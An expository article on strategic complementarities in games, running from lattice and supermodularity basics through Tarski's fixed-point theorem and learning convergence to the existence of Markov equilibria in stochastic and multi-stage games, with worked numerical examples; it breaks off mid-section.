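# Strategic complementarities in dynamic games: existence of Markov equilibria and convergence of myopic learning

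## What are strategic complementarities, and what do they guarantee in a one-shot game?

A game has strategic complementarities when a player's gain from a higher action does not fall, and typically grows, as the other players choose higher actions. In price competition, the textbook case, a shop loses fewer customers by raising its prices if the shop across the road has raised its own. Similarly, joining a communication network is more useful when more people have joined, and withdrawing money in a bank run makes more sense when other depositors are withdrawing theirs. With strategic substitutes, the opposite case, a player's gain from a higher action falls as the others choose higher actions. Firms that choose quantities instead of prices are often in this position, since a rival's extra output lowers the price for everybody.

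Game theorists care about strategic complementarities for two reasons. First, they guarantee that a one-shot game, where everyone acts once, has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, which is a list of strategies, one for each player and none of them randomised, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Many games have no such equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ, so whatever they show, the loser wants to switch. Second, even where an equilibrium exists, players who adjust step by step may circle around it for ever, and complementarities greatly reduce this problem in one-shot games. Both results are much harder to obtain in a stochastic game, which runs over many periods and in which actions move a state that affects later payoffs. Research on complementarities in dynamic games largely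 tries to find out when the results still hold, and it borrows nearly all its tools from the one-shot theory.

### An example with two players

Suppose two players choose effort levels a and b, each between 0 and 4, on a shared project. The first player's payoff is a(1 + 0.5b) − a²/2, and the second's is b(1 + 0.5a) − b²/2. Each unit of a player's effort returns 1 plus half of the partner's effort, and the cost grows with the square of the player's own effort.

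With b fixed, the first player's marginal payoff from raising a is 1 + 0.5b − a. This is zero at a = 1 + 0.5b, which is therefore the best response. A player's best response is 1 if the partner chooses 0, and 3 if the partner chooses 4. The two players' choices are best responses to each other only at a = b = 2, so this is the only equilibrium.

If both players start at 0 and each responds every round to what the other did last, play goes 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and on towards 2. If both start at 4, it goes 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and again towards 2. In both cases the distance from 2 halves each round.

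These results are unsurprising when the best response is linear, but most of them also hold without linearity, even when actions have several components or come only in whole units, and when payoffs have kinks or several peaks. The argument relies on the ordering of actions.

### Lattices, supermodular functions and increasing differences

Any two numbers can be ranked, but two actions with several parts, such as a price and an advertising budget, sometimes cannot. For example, (1, 3) is neither above nor below (2, 1). The theory allows this if the set of actions is a lattice, which is an ordered set in which any two elements x and y have a least upper bound, their join x ∨ y, and a greatest lower bound, their meet x ∧ y. For pairs of numbers, the join takes the larger entry in each place and the meet takes the smaller, so the join of (1, 3) and (2, 1) is (2, 3) and their meet is (1, 1).

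A lattice is complete if every subset, not just every pair, has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound in the lattice. The interval from 0 to 4, including its endpoints, is complete. The numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form a lattice that is not complete, because none of them is an upper bound for the whole set. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, which gave the one-shot theory much of its present form, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) mention that the pairs of numbers whose sum is at most 1 do not form a lattice. The set contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), but any pair above both has a sum of at least 2. A budget split between two activities has this shape, so budget constraints are awkward for the theory.

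A function f on a lattice is supermodular if, for all x and y,

f(x) + f(y) ≤ f(x ∧ y) + f(x ∨ y).

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has values 3 and 2 at (1, 3) and (2, 1), which add up to 5. At their meet (1, 1) and join (2, 3), its values are 1 and 6, which add up to 7. The total is higher when high is paired with high and low with low, which is what it means for the two arguments to reinforce each other. The function −x₁x₂ is not supermodular, because its total at the meet and join is −7, which is less than its total of −5 at the original points. A smooth function on a box is supermodular exactly when its second cross-derivative is zero or positive for every pair of different arguments, a result due to the operations researcher Donald Topkis. This condition does not restrict how the function curves in any single argument, so a supermodular function need not be concave.

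Increasing differences is the same idea applied between a choice x and something outside the chooser's control, y. The function f(x, y) has increasing differences if, for any x above x′, the gain f(x, y) − f(x′, y) does not fall as y rises. In the effort game, the first player's gain from moving from a = 1 to a = 2 rises with the partner's effort b. The move changes the payoff from 0.5 to 0 if b = 0, from 1.5 to 2 if b = 2, and from 2.5 to 4 if b = 4, so the gains are −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5.

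In a game, supermodularity describes how the parts of a player's own strategy interact in that player's payoff, and increasing differences describes how that strategy interacts with the other players' strategies. When a strategy is a single number, supermodularity holds automatically, because the join and meet of two numbers are those same two numbers.

### Why optimal choices rise

Topkis's monotonicity theorem connects these definitions to behaviour. If f(x, y) is supermodular in x and has increasing differences in x and y, the optimal x rises weakly with y. Because there may be several optimal choices, the exact result is that if x is optimal at y and x′ is optimal at some lower y′, then the join x ∨ x′ is optimal at y and the meet x ∧ x′ is optimal at y′. Where a largest and a smallest optimal choice exist, neither falls as y rises.

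The argument is short when the player chooses a single number. Suppose 2 is optimal at the lower y′ and 1 is optimal at the higher y. Moving from 1 to 2 does not lower the payoff at y′, so by increasing differences it does not lower the payoff at y either, and 2 must also be optimal there.

The general proof has one more move. Since x′ is optimal at y′, going from x ∧ x′ up to x′ does not lose anything at y′. By increasing differences it loses nothing at y either. Supermodularity then gives

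f(x ∨ x′, y) − f(x, y) ≥ f(x′, y) − f(x ∧ x′, y) ≥ 0,

so x ∨ x′ does at least as well as x, which was already optimal. The argument for the meet is the mirror image.

Amir (2019), in *Supermodularity and Complementarity in Economic Theory*, makes it the main point of the method that the conclusion follows from the complementarity itself, and that the usual assumptions of smoothness, concavity and interior solutions were needed only for the older technique of differentiating a first-order condition.

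Suppose the two players of the effort game can choose only 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The earlier formula, 1 + 0.5b, then sometimes gives a value halfway between two of these options, which leaves the player indifferent between them.

| Partner's action | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest best response | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Largest best response | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Both rows move in jumps, but neither ever goes down.

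### Why a rising map has a fixed point

An equilibrium is a fixed point of the best responses, meaning a strategy profile that is a best response to itself. The usual existence proofs rely on continuity, but the proof here relies on a theorem about order. *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications* (Tarski, 1955) shows that if F is a nondecreasing map from a complete lattice into itself, so that x ≤ y implies F(x) ≤ F(y), then F has a fixed point. The fixed points also form a complete lattice, so there is a least and a greatest one.

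To prove that F has a greatest fixed point, let C be the set of points x with x ≤ F(x). C is not empty, because it contains the bottom of the lattice. Let u be the least upper bound of C, which exists because the lattice is complete. For each x in C, x ≤ u, so x ≤ F(x) ≤ F(u). F(u) is therefore an upper bound of C, and since u is the least one, u ≤ F(u). Applying F to both sides gives F(u) ≤ F(F(u)), so F(u) is in C and F(u) ≤ u. The two inequalities make u a fixed point. Every other fixed point is also in C and so lies below u. The same argument with the order reversed gives the least fixed point.

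On the interval from 0 to 4, the map 1 + 0.5b is at least b when b is between 0 and 2, and the largest of these points is 2. It is at most b when b is between 2 and 4, and the smallest of these points is also 2. In the whole-unit version, the largest best response is at least b when b is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so its greatest fixed point is 3. The smallest best response is at most b when b is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so its least fixed point is 1.

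In one dimension, a nondecreasing map has a fixed point even if it jumps. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal, where the response equals the action, and ends on or below it. Because the map can jump only upwards, it cannot get from above the diagonal to below it without touching it. A map that jumps down can skip the diagonal. For example, if the response is 3 to any action below 2 and 1 to any other action, no action is a response to itself.

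Tarski reports Anne Davis's result that every nondecreasing map on a lattice has a fixed point only if the lattice is complete.

### Equilibria of a supermodular game

Topkis introduced supermodular games in 1979. In Milgrom and Roberts's version, each player's strategies form a complete lattice, and each player's payoff is supermodular in their own strategy, with increasing differences between that strategy and the other players' strategies. Milgrom and Roberts also assume a mild continuity condition and an upper bound on payoffs, which ensure that best responses exist. By Topkis's theorem, each player's largest best response is then nondecreasing in the others' strategies. Together, these largest best responses define a nondecreasing map from the set of strategy profiles to itself. Since that set is a complete lattice, by Tarski's theorem the map has a greatest fixed point, which is the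 highest equilibrium. The smallest best responses give the lowest equilibrium in the same way. A pure-strategy equilibrium therefore exists, and all equilibria lie between these two.

Vives (1990), in *Nash equilibrium with strategic complementarities*, stressed that this does not require payoffs to be quasiconcave, as the standard existence theorems do. When an action is a single number, quasiconcavity means that the payoff rises to one peak and then falls. Vives also showed that under stronger conditions the equilibria, ordered among themselves, form a complete lattice. The least equilibrium above two given equilibria may still be higher than their join in the full set of profiles, because that join need not be an equilibrium.

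The best-response steps in the effort game also work in general. Every player starts at the lowest strategy and, in each round, moves to the smallest best response to the previous profile. The first round cannot lower anyone's strategy, and by monotonicity each later round's responses are at least as high as those before. The sequence therefore never falls, so completeness gives it a limit, and continuity of payoffs makes that limit an equilibrium. It is the least equilibrium because the sequence stays at or below every equilibrium e. If the current profile is at or below e, the smallest best response to it is at or below the smallest best response to e, which is itself at or below e. The same steps downwards from the highest profile, with largest best responses, lead to the greatest equilibrium. In the effort game with whole units, play goes from 0 to 1 and stops, and from 4 to 3 and stops.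 The equilibria are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3).

These three equilibria also illustrate what economists call a coordination failure. Each player earns 1 in the lowest equilibrium, 2 in the middle one and 3 in the highest, so both prefer the highest, yet at (1, 1) neither gains by moving alone. Milgrom and Roberts proved more generally that when every player's payoff rises with the others' strategies, the greatest equilibrium is the best one for everybody and the least is the worst. Both players may still earn more at an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. If both chose 4, each would earn 4, but either could then earn 4.5 by dropping to 3.

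Complementarity also magnifies the effect of outside changes. If a parameter t replaces the 1 in the payoff and players can again choose from the full interval, the best response is t + 0.5b and the equilibrium is 2t. Raising t from 1 to 1.2 makes each player want to raise their action by 0.2 at first, then further because the partner has also moved, for a total rise of 0.4. *Games of Strategic Complementarities* (Vives, 2007) gives the rule for a symmetric game with many players. At a stable equilibrium, the direct effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − r), where r, between 0 and 1, is the slope of the best response. With r = 0.5 the multiplier is 2. If there are several equilibria, a parameter that raises every player's gain from higher actions pushes up the least and greatest equilibria, but not necessarily those in between.

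### Where learning ends up

Best-response steps from the lowest or highest strategies are a special case, since players may start anywhere and may learn less mechanically. To cover these other cases, Milgrom and Roberts first asked which strategies a player could sensibly use.

In the effort game with the full interval, the partner's action lies between 0 and 4. Against any such action, a choice above 3 does worse than 3, and a choice below 1 does worse than 1, so sensible players stay between 1 and 3. If both do so, the same reasoning narrows the range to between 1.5 and 2.5, and another round narrows it to between 1.75 and 2.25. The ends of these ranges are the two sequences of best responses, from below and from above. In every supermodular game, repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies, those that do worse than some other strategy whatever the other players do, leaves nothing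 outside the range between the least and the greatest equilibrium. Mixed equilibria, in which players randomise, also lie in that range. If there is only one pure equilibrium, no other kind of equilibrium exists.

Learning narrows play in the same way. Milgrom and Roberts call a process adaptive if, for any date, there is a later date after which players choose only within the range of best responses to mixtures of what the others have played since the first date. This weak condition covers players who best respond to the others' last move, players who best respond to the frequencies of the others' past moves (fictitious play), and players who learn by Bayesian updating. All play lies between the lowest and highest profiles, so it eventually lies between the smallest best response to the lowest profile and the largest best response to the highest. Once the players' recent experience comes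 only from that narrower range, their choices eventually fall within a still narrower one. From any starting point, play ends up between the least and greatest equilibria, and it converges if the two coincide.

When the lowest and highest equilibria differ, play may never settle. Take a game in which two players each choose Low or High, earn 1 each if both choose Low, 2 each if both choose High, and nothing otherwise. Both matching pairs are equilibria. If one player starts at Low and the other at High, and each always plays a best response to the other's last move, they swap actions forever. The theorem still holds, but it rules out nothing, since the two equilibria are the lowest and highest profiles in the game. The guarantee is strong when all players first move in the same direction. In their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) state that, with continuous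 payoffs, best-response play climbs to an equilibrium if no player's largest best response to the starting profile is below that player's starting action. The mirror image holds for a start from which play descends.

### How much depends on the order

The analyst chooses which actions count as higher, and this choice can give a game complementarities. Two firms that compete in quantities play a game of substitutes, but if the analyst reverses the order of the second firm's actions, so that lower output counts as a higher action, the game has complementarities and all the results apply. This does not work with three such firms, because at least two of them remain substitutes however the orders are reversed.

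The freedom to choose the order weakens what complementarities predict, as Echenique (2001) shows in *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*. In any game with at least two pure equilibria, one can rank one equilibrium as the lowest profile and another as the highest, and leave everything in between unranked. The best responses are then nondecreasing and the profiles form a complete lattice. So practically every game with several equilibria has complementarities under some order, and the prediction that play ends between the lowest and highest equilibria excludes nothing. Echenique concludes that complementarity has little predictive power without further structure. That seems right, but mainly for orders constructed from equilibria that are already known. When the order comes with the problem, as it does with prices, effort or capital stocks, the bounds can be tight. Milgrom and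 Roberts found a single equilibrium in price competition under several standard demand functions, and hence convergence from any starting point.

Whether real competitors behave this way has to be tested with data, and the answer can differ between firms in the same industry. Vives and Vravosinos cite work on Belgian manufacturing in which large firms responded strongly to their competitors' prices while small firms did not respond at all.

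The right order is also not always obvious. Milgrom and Roberts model an arms race over many years that is supermodular when strategies are ordered by the stock of arms held each year, but not when they are ordered by yearly investment. In their model, each country fixes its whole path of stocks at the outset, so it makes a single choice covering all the years. The one-shot theorems do not settle what happens when countries observe each other's stocks and react.

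### Ordering probability distributions

Once actions influence an uncertain future, a player compares probability distributions instead of numbers, which requires a definition of when one distribution is "higher" than another. The standard definition is first-order stochastic dominance. Distribution P dominates distribution Q if every nondecreasing function has at least as high an average under P as under Q. So anyone who prefers more to less likes P at least as well as Q, whatever their attitude to risk. For a quantity on a line, P dominates Q exactly when, for every threshold, P gives at least as much probability as Q to values at or above it.

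Suppose a firm's capital next year can be 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under Q and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 under P. P dominates Q because it gives a higher chance of reaching at least 1 (0.7 against 0.5) and of reaching 2 (0.4 against 0.2). Many pairs of distributions cannot be ranked this way. For example, having capital of 1 for certain gives the same average as an even chance of 0 or 2, but a higher chance of reaching at least 1 and a lower chance of reaching 2.

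Distributions on a line still form a lattice under this order, but in several dimensions they generally do not. *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2019) gives an example taken from earlier work on stochastic orders. Let two firms each have capital 0 or 1. In one lottery, both have 1 or both have 0, with even chances. In the other, exactly one firm has 1, and it is equally likely to be either. Two further lotteries lie below both of these. In the first, the second firm always has 0 and the first has an even chance of 1. In the second, the first firm always has 0 and the second has an even chance of 1. No lottery lies above both of these lower lotteries and below both of the original ones. A greatest lower bound of the original pair would have to do so, so none exists, and Tarski's theorem does not apply directly.

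Che and colleagues proved a replacement that requires only that the ordered set be compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and have a lowest and a highest element. A nondecreasing map on such a set still has a least and a greatest fixed point. The distributions over a box of states meet these conditions.

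## Why is a Markov equilibrium not guaranteed?

In a stochastic game the players interact over many periods, and their actions in one period affect the conditions they face in the next. The state, s, describes those conditions, such as firms' capital stocks, the size of a fish population or the strength of demand. Each period the players see the state, choose actions simultaneously and receive payoffs that depend on the state and on everyone's actions. The next state is random, and the transition kernel, Q(· | s, a), gives its probability distribution when the current state is s and the players' actions are a. Each player maximises the expected sum of payoffs, with a payoff n periods away multiplied by βⁿ, where the discount factor β is between 0 and 1.

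A strategy in such a game can be very complicated, since today's action may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov strategy depends only on the current state. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, informally describe it as depending only on payoff-relevant past events. A Markov strategy is stationary if it uses the same rule in every period. A Markov equilibrium is a profile of Markov strategies from which no player gains by deviating, whatever the current state.

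Suppose two cafés share a street that is either busy or quiet. Each café earns 5 in a busy period and 1 in a quiet one, and can pay 1 for a promotion. The next period is busy with probability 0.1 if neither café promotes, 0.3 if one does and 0.8 if both do, regardless of today's state. The discount factor is 0.9.

Let D be the extra value to a café of being on a busy street instead of a quiet one, counting all future periods. If the other café does not promote, promoting adds 0.9 × 0.2 × D to a café's expected future payoff, which covers the cost of promoting if D is above 5.56. If the other café does promote, promoting adds 0.9 × 0.5 × D, which covers the cost if D is above 2.22.

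If the cafés behave the same way in both states, D is 4, the difference in current earnings. Each café then wants to promote exactly when the other does, so "always promote" and "never promote" are both stationary Markov equilibria. In a third equilibrium, both cafés promote only when the street is quiet. Current payoffs then differ by 5, but a quiet street is more likely to be busy next period, so D = 5 − 0.63D, or about 3.07, which is still between the two thresholds. Promoting only when the street is busy is not an equilibrium, because D would be about 8.1 and each café would want to promote in quiet periods too.

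So D depends on the strategies, and the strategies depend on D. In general, let vᵢ(s) be player i's expected discounted payoff from state s on. In each state the players in effect play a one-shot game with payoffs

uᵢ(s, a) + β E[vᵢ(s′) | s, a],

where uᵢ is the current payoff, s′ is the next state, and the expectation times β is the continuation value. Stationary strategies form a Markov equilibrium exactly when they are a Nash equilibrium of this one-shot game in every state and the values v are the ones those strategies produce. To find an equilibrium is to find values v that reproduce themselves.

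### Finitely many states, and a continuum

With finitely many states and actions, such values always exist if players may randomise. Shapley proved this in 1953 for two players with exactly opposed interests, in the paper that introduced stochastic games. Fink extended the result to any number of players in 1964, as Page (2016) recounts in *Stationary Markov Equilibria for Approximable Discounted Stochastic Games*. A stationary profile is here a finite list of probabilities, one for each player, state and action. Any mixture of two best responses to a profile is also a best response, and limits of best responses are best responses to the limiting profile. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore gives a profile that is a best response to itself. Randomisation is sometimes necessary, since matching pennies repeated forever in a single state is a stochastic game with no Markov equilibrium in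 pure strategies.

The argument fails when the state varies continuously, as capital, prices and resource stocks usually do. A stationary strategy is then a function on infinitely many states. The fixed-point theorems require every sequence of value functions to have a convergent subsequence, and the form of convergence that guarantees this is based on averages over ranges of states, not values at each state.

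The problem is that a limit of equilibria need not be an equilibrium, as the Low and High coordination game from the previous section shows. Its equilibria give each player a payoff of 1 at Low, 2 at High and 2/3 if both randomise. Now suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the players use the Low and High equilibria in alternate narrow intervals of this range. As the intervals shrink, the payoffs converge in the averaged sense to 1.5 in every state, but 1.5 is not an equilibrium payoff in any state.

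A coin toss that everyone can see would solve this, because the players could choose High after heads and Low after tails and earn 1.5 on average. Nowak and Raghavan (1992) and Duffie et al. (1994) used this idea to prove that stationary equilibria with such a public signal exist under standard conditions. By Page's account, whether they always exist without the signal was an open question from 1976 until 2013.

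### Games without a stationary equilibrium

*Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium* (Levy, 2013) gives examples in which no stationary Markov equilibrium exists. In one example, a state consists of a generation number and an infinite sequence of +1s and −1s. Only the current generation's player acts, choosing L or R. Play then either stops for good or moves to the next generation, with the first entry of the sequence removed. The payoffs make the current player want to match the next player's expected action if the first entry is +1, and to do the opposite if it is −1.

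Suppose for simplicity that nobody randomises. Changing the sign of any one entry, even the millionth, then reverses the current player's action, because it turns one match along the chain into a mismatch or one mismatch into a match. But strategies must be measurable, a regularity condition that expected payoffs generally need to be well defined. A measurable function of an infinite sequence is close to some function of finitely many entries, for example the first thousand. If entry 1,001 changes sign, the true action changes but the approximation does not, so the approximation is wrong for half of all sequences. No measurable strategy can therefore follow the rule. Levy's proof also covers randomised play, and it uses finitely many players by repeating the generations in a long cycle.

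This game does not even have approximate stationary equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating, and small changes to the payoffs, the kernel or the discount factor do not restore existence. Levy notes that such games do have equilibria in strategies that depend on the history, so existence fails only for stationary strategies, the simple kind that most applied work uses.

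In that construction, the current state and actions determine the next state with certainty or close to it, so the lack of noise might seem to be the problem. Economists often assume that every possible distribution of the next state has a density relative to one fixed distribution, so that play cannot jump to a single chosen point in a continuum. This assumption guarantees approximate stationary equilibria but not exact ones. Levy's second construction was meant to show this, but McLennan found an error in it. Levy and McLennan (2015), in *Corrigendum to "Discounted Stochastic Games with No Stationary Nash Equilibrium"*, published a replacement that works for every discount factor.

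The replacement has eight players, and its state t is a number between 0 and 1. After each period, play moves to a random state between t and 1 with probability at most 1/16, and otherwise jumps to state 1, where all payoffs are zero for ever. The expected future payoffs of two of the players can be plotted as a point in the plane. The direction of this point from the origin determines what two other players do, and their choices affect current play in a way that makes the point move away from the origin as t rises. But the point must be at the origin when t reaches 1, because all payoffs there are zero.

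The contradiction would disappear if the two steering players were indifferent, but that would require the point's direction to follow a reference curve that Levy built into their payoffs. The point's path has a slope at almost every t, while the reference curve is as jagged as the path of a Brownian motion, so the direction almost never matches the curve. Page attributes the non-existence to one-shot games whose equilibria form a closed loop. That explanation fits the withdrawn construction, but the equilibria of the replacement's central game form a chain with two ends.

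In both valid constructions, some players want to do the opposite of what others do, so neither is a game of strategic complementarities. The constructions don't settle whether complementarity would guarantee a Markov equilibrium. There is some reason to hope it would, since Tarski's fixed-point theorem requires neither convexity nor continuity.

### Noise as a remedy

Restricting the kernel can also restore existence. In Duggan's (2012) noisy stochastic games, the state includes a random shock whose distribution does not depend directly on the previous state and actions. The shock can affect payoffs, but players can also use it to randomize between equilibria. In the coordination game, they could play the High equilibrium for half of the shock values and the Low one for the rest. Players in the previous period cannot influence the shock, so they care only about the average payoff, which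 is 1.5. This makes averages outside the original set of equilibrium payoffs attainable without an extra signal.

He and Sun (2017), in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, turned this into a general condition. The density of the next state must be a finite sum of products,

q(s′ | s, a) = q₁(s′, s, a) w₁(s′) + … + q_J(s′, s, a) w_J(s′).

The factors w₁ to w_J do not depend on the current state or actions. The factors q₁ to q_J do, but they may depend on s′ only through coarse information, and some randomness in s′ must remain once that information is known. Under this condition a stationary Markov equilibrium exists for general payoffs. The condition covers Duggan's games and games with shocks whose distribution depends on discrete choices, such as whether a firm entered the market last period. He and Sun also show that it is tight for proofs that go through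 the one-shot games, so proving existence under a substantially weaker condition would need a different method.

These results concern mixed strategies, and they do not show whether players who adjust step by step would reach the equilibrium. In one-shot games, the theory of complementarities gives both a pure-strategy equilibrium and a way for players to reach it, so it would be useful to apply the theory to the dynamic game as a whole.

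### Complementarity in each period is not enough

A game can have complementarities in every period but lose them when the periods are combined. Suppose two firms first decide whether to invest, at a cost of 1.2, then see each other's decisions and choose how much effort to make. In this second stage, a firm that chooses effort e while its rival chooses f earns eW − e²/2 + f, where W is the number of firms that invested. There are no obvious substitutes here, since investment by either firm makes effort more worthwhile and each firm benefits from the other's effort.

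Each firm's best effort is W, or the limit on effort if that is lower. If firms can choose any effort up to 2, each earns 0, 1.5 or 4 in the second stage when zero, one or two firms have invested. The gain from investing is 1.5 if the rival has not invested and 2.5 if it has, so investments are complements. If the limit on effort is 1, the payoffs become 0, 1.5 and 2.5, and the gain from investing is 1.5 if the rival has not invested but only 1 if it has. Investing costs 1.2, so each firm then wants to invest only if the other does not.

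The limit matters because part of the reward for investing is that the rival works harder later. A single investment pushes the rival to its limit, so a second cannot raise its effort further. In a one-shot game, a player compares actions with the others' behaviour held fixed, but in a dynamic game, changing today's action also changes what the others do tomorrow, and this indirect effect can work against the direct one.

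The same difficulty arises in price competition. Vives and Vravosinos describe work by Jun and Vives on two firms that compete forever in continuous time. When changing prices is costly, the static complementarity carries over to the future. When changing production is costly, it turns into substitutability over time. If one firm produces more today, its rival produces less tomorrow because the first firm will find it costly to cut back.

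### How rare are dynamic games of complementarities?

One could require complementarity in the whole game, treating each player's complete plan as a single choice. Echenique did this for games with several stages in *Extensive-form games and strategic complementarities* (2000; journal version 2004). In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies form an equilibrium from every point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Markov equilibria have this property too. Echenique proved that the subgame-perfect equilibria of a game with complementarities form a non-empty complete lattice, as Nash equilibria do in one-shot games with complementarities. But the result applies to few games, because Echenique found that the games it covers are "a very restrictive class of games".

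*Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games* (Feng and Sabarwal, 2020) works out how restrictive it is in the simplest case, where two players each choose between two actions, see the result, and choose between two actions again. In one example, two firms first decide whether to keep an existing technology or invest in a new one, and then whether to produce a low or a high quantity. Investing and producing a high quantity are the higher actions. Firm 1's total payoffs over both stages are below, and firm 2's are symmetric.

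| Firm 1's choices | Firm 2 keeps, then low | Firm 2 keeps, then high | Firm 2 invests, then low | Firm 2 invests, then high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, then low | 18 | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| Keep, then high | 8 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| Invest, then low | 2 | 7 | 4 | −4 |
| Invest, then high | 10 | 16 | 1 | 13 |

If firm 2 keeps the old technology, firm 1 does best to keep it too and produce low. If firm 2 invests, firm 1 does best to keep the old technology but produce high, because it benefits from spillovers from firm 2's new technology. This holds whatever firm 2 produces, because 17 is higher than any payoff outside the top row in the first two columns, and 14 is higher than any payoff outside the second row in the last two. Firm 1's best response therefore rises with firm 2's strategy. The game has two subgame-perfect equilibria, and in both the firms keep the old technology, produce low and earn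 18 each. The equilibria differ only in what the firms would do if both had invested.

The example nevertheless fails Echenique's definition, which requires payoffs to satisfy ordinal versions of supermodularity and increasing differences. These conditions require only that if a higher choice raises a player's payoff, or at least does not lower it, the same is true when the player's other choices or the rival's choices are higher. A plan in a two-stage game specifies an action for every possible first-stage outcome, including outcomes that the plan itself prevents. Suppose firm 2 invests and then produces low. If firm 1 keeps the old technology, changing its instruction for this outcome from "produce low" to "produce high" raises its payoff from 6 to 14. If firm 1 invests, the instruction is never used, so changing it gains nothing. This violates the conditions, because investing is the higher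 first-stage choice and the change should still raise firm 1's payoff.

The same reasoning applies to any payoffs. Raising firm 1's instruction for the outcome in which it keeps the old technology and firm 2 invests cannot bring a gain, because that gain would vanish if firm 1 invested. It cannot bring a loss either, because raising the instruction makes no difference if firm 2 keeps the old technology, and a change that does no harm against a lower strategy must do no harm against a higher one. Firm 1 must therefore be indifferent between low and high production after this outcome. A symmetric argument gives the same result when firm 1 invests and firm 2 keeps the old technology. With three players, Feng and Sabarwal found that each player must be indifferent in six of the eight second-stage games.

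The two ways of defining complementarity give such different answers because the payoff conditions force certain payoffs to be exactly equal, while increasing best responses need only strict inequalities, like 17 > 16 and 14 > 13 in the example, which survive small changes in the payoffs. A two-stage game of this kind has 16 possible endings, so 32 payoffs describe it, and each game can be treated as a point in a 32-dimensional space. The games that satisfy the payoff conditions have measure zero in that space, just as a flat sheet has no volume. Feng and Sabarwal proved that the games with increasing best responses have infinite measure, and that Echenique's lattice theorem still holds for them if best responses also rise in each second-stage game. The payoff conditions still hold only on a set of measure zero when games of substitutes are counted as well.

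Infinite measure does not show that these games are common, because the space of all games also has infinite measure. When no two of a player's payoffs are equal, Feng and Sabarwal's characterisation requires one course of action ending in low production to beat all others whenever the rival keeps in the first stage, and one ending in high production to beat all others whenever the rival invests. The player's first-stage choice must also not fall when the rival's rises. If all payoffs are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, a particular course of action is dominant in this way with probability 1/24 for each first-stage action of the rival. Three combinations are allowed, so a player has increasing best responses with probability 3 × (1/24)² = 1/192, and both players do in about one game in 37,000. Real games are not random draws, but complementarity across stages clearly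 needs a good deal of structure.

### When it does carry over

*Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games* (Vives, 2009) gives sufficient conditions for complementarities to be preserved in games with a finite number of periods. The method is to solve the last stage, substitute its equilibrium into the payoffs, and check whether the resulting first-stage game still has complementarities.

Take two firms with first-stage actions x and y and second-stage actions e and f, where x and e belong to firm 1. Assume that firm 1's total payoff u has increasing differences in every pair of these variables, and firm 2's likewise. The second-stage game is then supermodular for each x and y, and its highest and lowest equilibria rise with both. Firm 1's own later action is already optimal, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on the payoff, and the gain from a slightly higher x is

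∂u/∂x + (∂u/∂f)(∂f/∂x).

First-stage complementarity requires this gain not to fall as y rises. When one differentiates it with respect to y, the assumed complementarities take care of every term except two:

(∂²u/∂f²)(∂f/∂x)(∂f/∂y) + (∂u/∂f)(∂²f/∂x∂y).

The first of these is non-negative if firm 1's payoff is convex in the rival's later action, meaning that each further increase in f is worth at least as much as the last. The second is non-negative if firm 1's payoff rises with f and if f is supermodular in the first-stage actions. Vives and Vravosinos state these conditions for two-stage games, in addition to the complementarities. In the investment example, payoffs are linear in the rival's effort, so the convexity condition holds. With a limit of 1, however, the rival's effort is 0 if neither firm invests and 1 if one or both do. The second investment adds nothing to effort, while the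 first adds 1, so effort is not supermodular in investment.

For longer games, Vives also requires the next state to be increasing and supermodular in the current state and actions, and the equilibrium in each period to be continuous and supermodular in the state. The last requirement is awkward because it restricts the equilibrium itself, not just the payoffs and the kernel that the modeller chooses. If the final period is known, one can check this requirement stage by stage, working backwards. An infinite-horizon game has no final period to start from, so the complementarity has to come from conditions on the transition kernel.

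## How can complementarity be carried from one period to the next?

If a game has no final period to work back from, we can assume one, after which the future is worth nothing. We then compute what a player would do with one period left, then with two, and so on. With discounting, the assumed ending matters less the further away it is. If complementarity carries over from each step of this calculation to the next, it holds at every step.

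In each step, a player in state x chooses an action a to maximise

W(x, a, z) = π(x, a, z) + β E[V(x′, z) | x, a, z].

Here x is the player's own state, such as a firm's capital, π is the current payoff, β is the discount factor and V(x′, z) is the value of being in state x′ next period. The variable z is the other players' contribution, such as their average state. For now, z stays constant over time and the player takes it as given. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (Adlakha and Johari, 2010) makes this assumption for games with very many players, and its proof gives the step in full.

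V must have two properties that the step then reproduces. It must be nondecreasing in the state, and it must have increasing differences in x and z, so that a better state is worth more when the others contribute more. The current payoff must also be nondecreasing in x, supermodular in (x, a) and have increasing differences between (x, a) and z. The conditions on the transition kernel are similar:

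- A higher x, a or z leads to a higher distribution of the next state, in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.
- The kernel is stochastically supermodular in (x, a), so the expected value of every nondecreasing function of the next state is supermodular in x and a.
- The kernel has stochastically increasing differences in (x, a) and z, so the expected value of every such function has increasing differences between (x, a) and z.

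These conditions are strong because they must hold for every nondecreasing function. They are stated this way because V is calculated from the model, so a modeller who writes down the kernel does not yet know which nondecreasing function V will be. *Supermodular value functions and supermodular correspondences* (Dziewulski and Quah, 2016) traces the idea of stochastic supermodularity to a 1968 work by Topkis, who called it stochastic convexity.

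### Averaging over the next state

With only two states, 0 and 1, the kernel is a single number, the probability q(x, a, z) that the next state is 1. The expected value of the future is

V(0, z) + q(x, a, z) [V(1, z) − V(0, z)].

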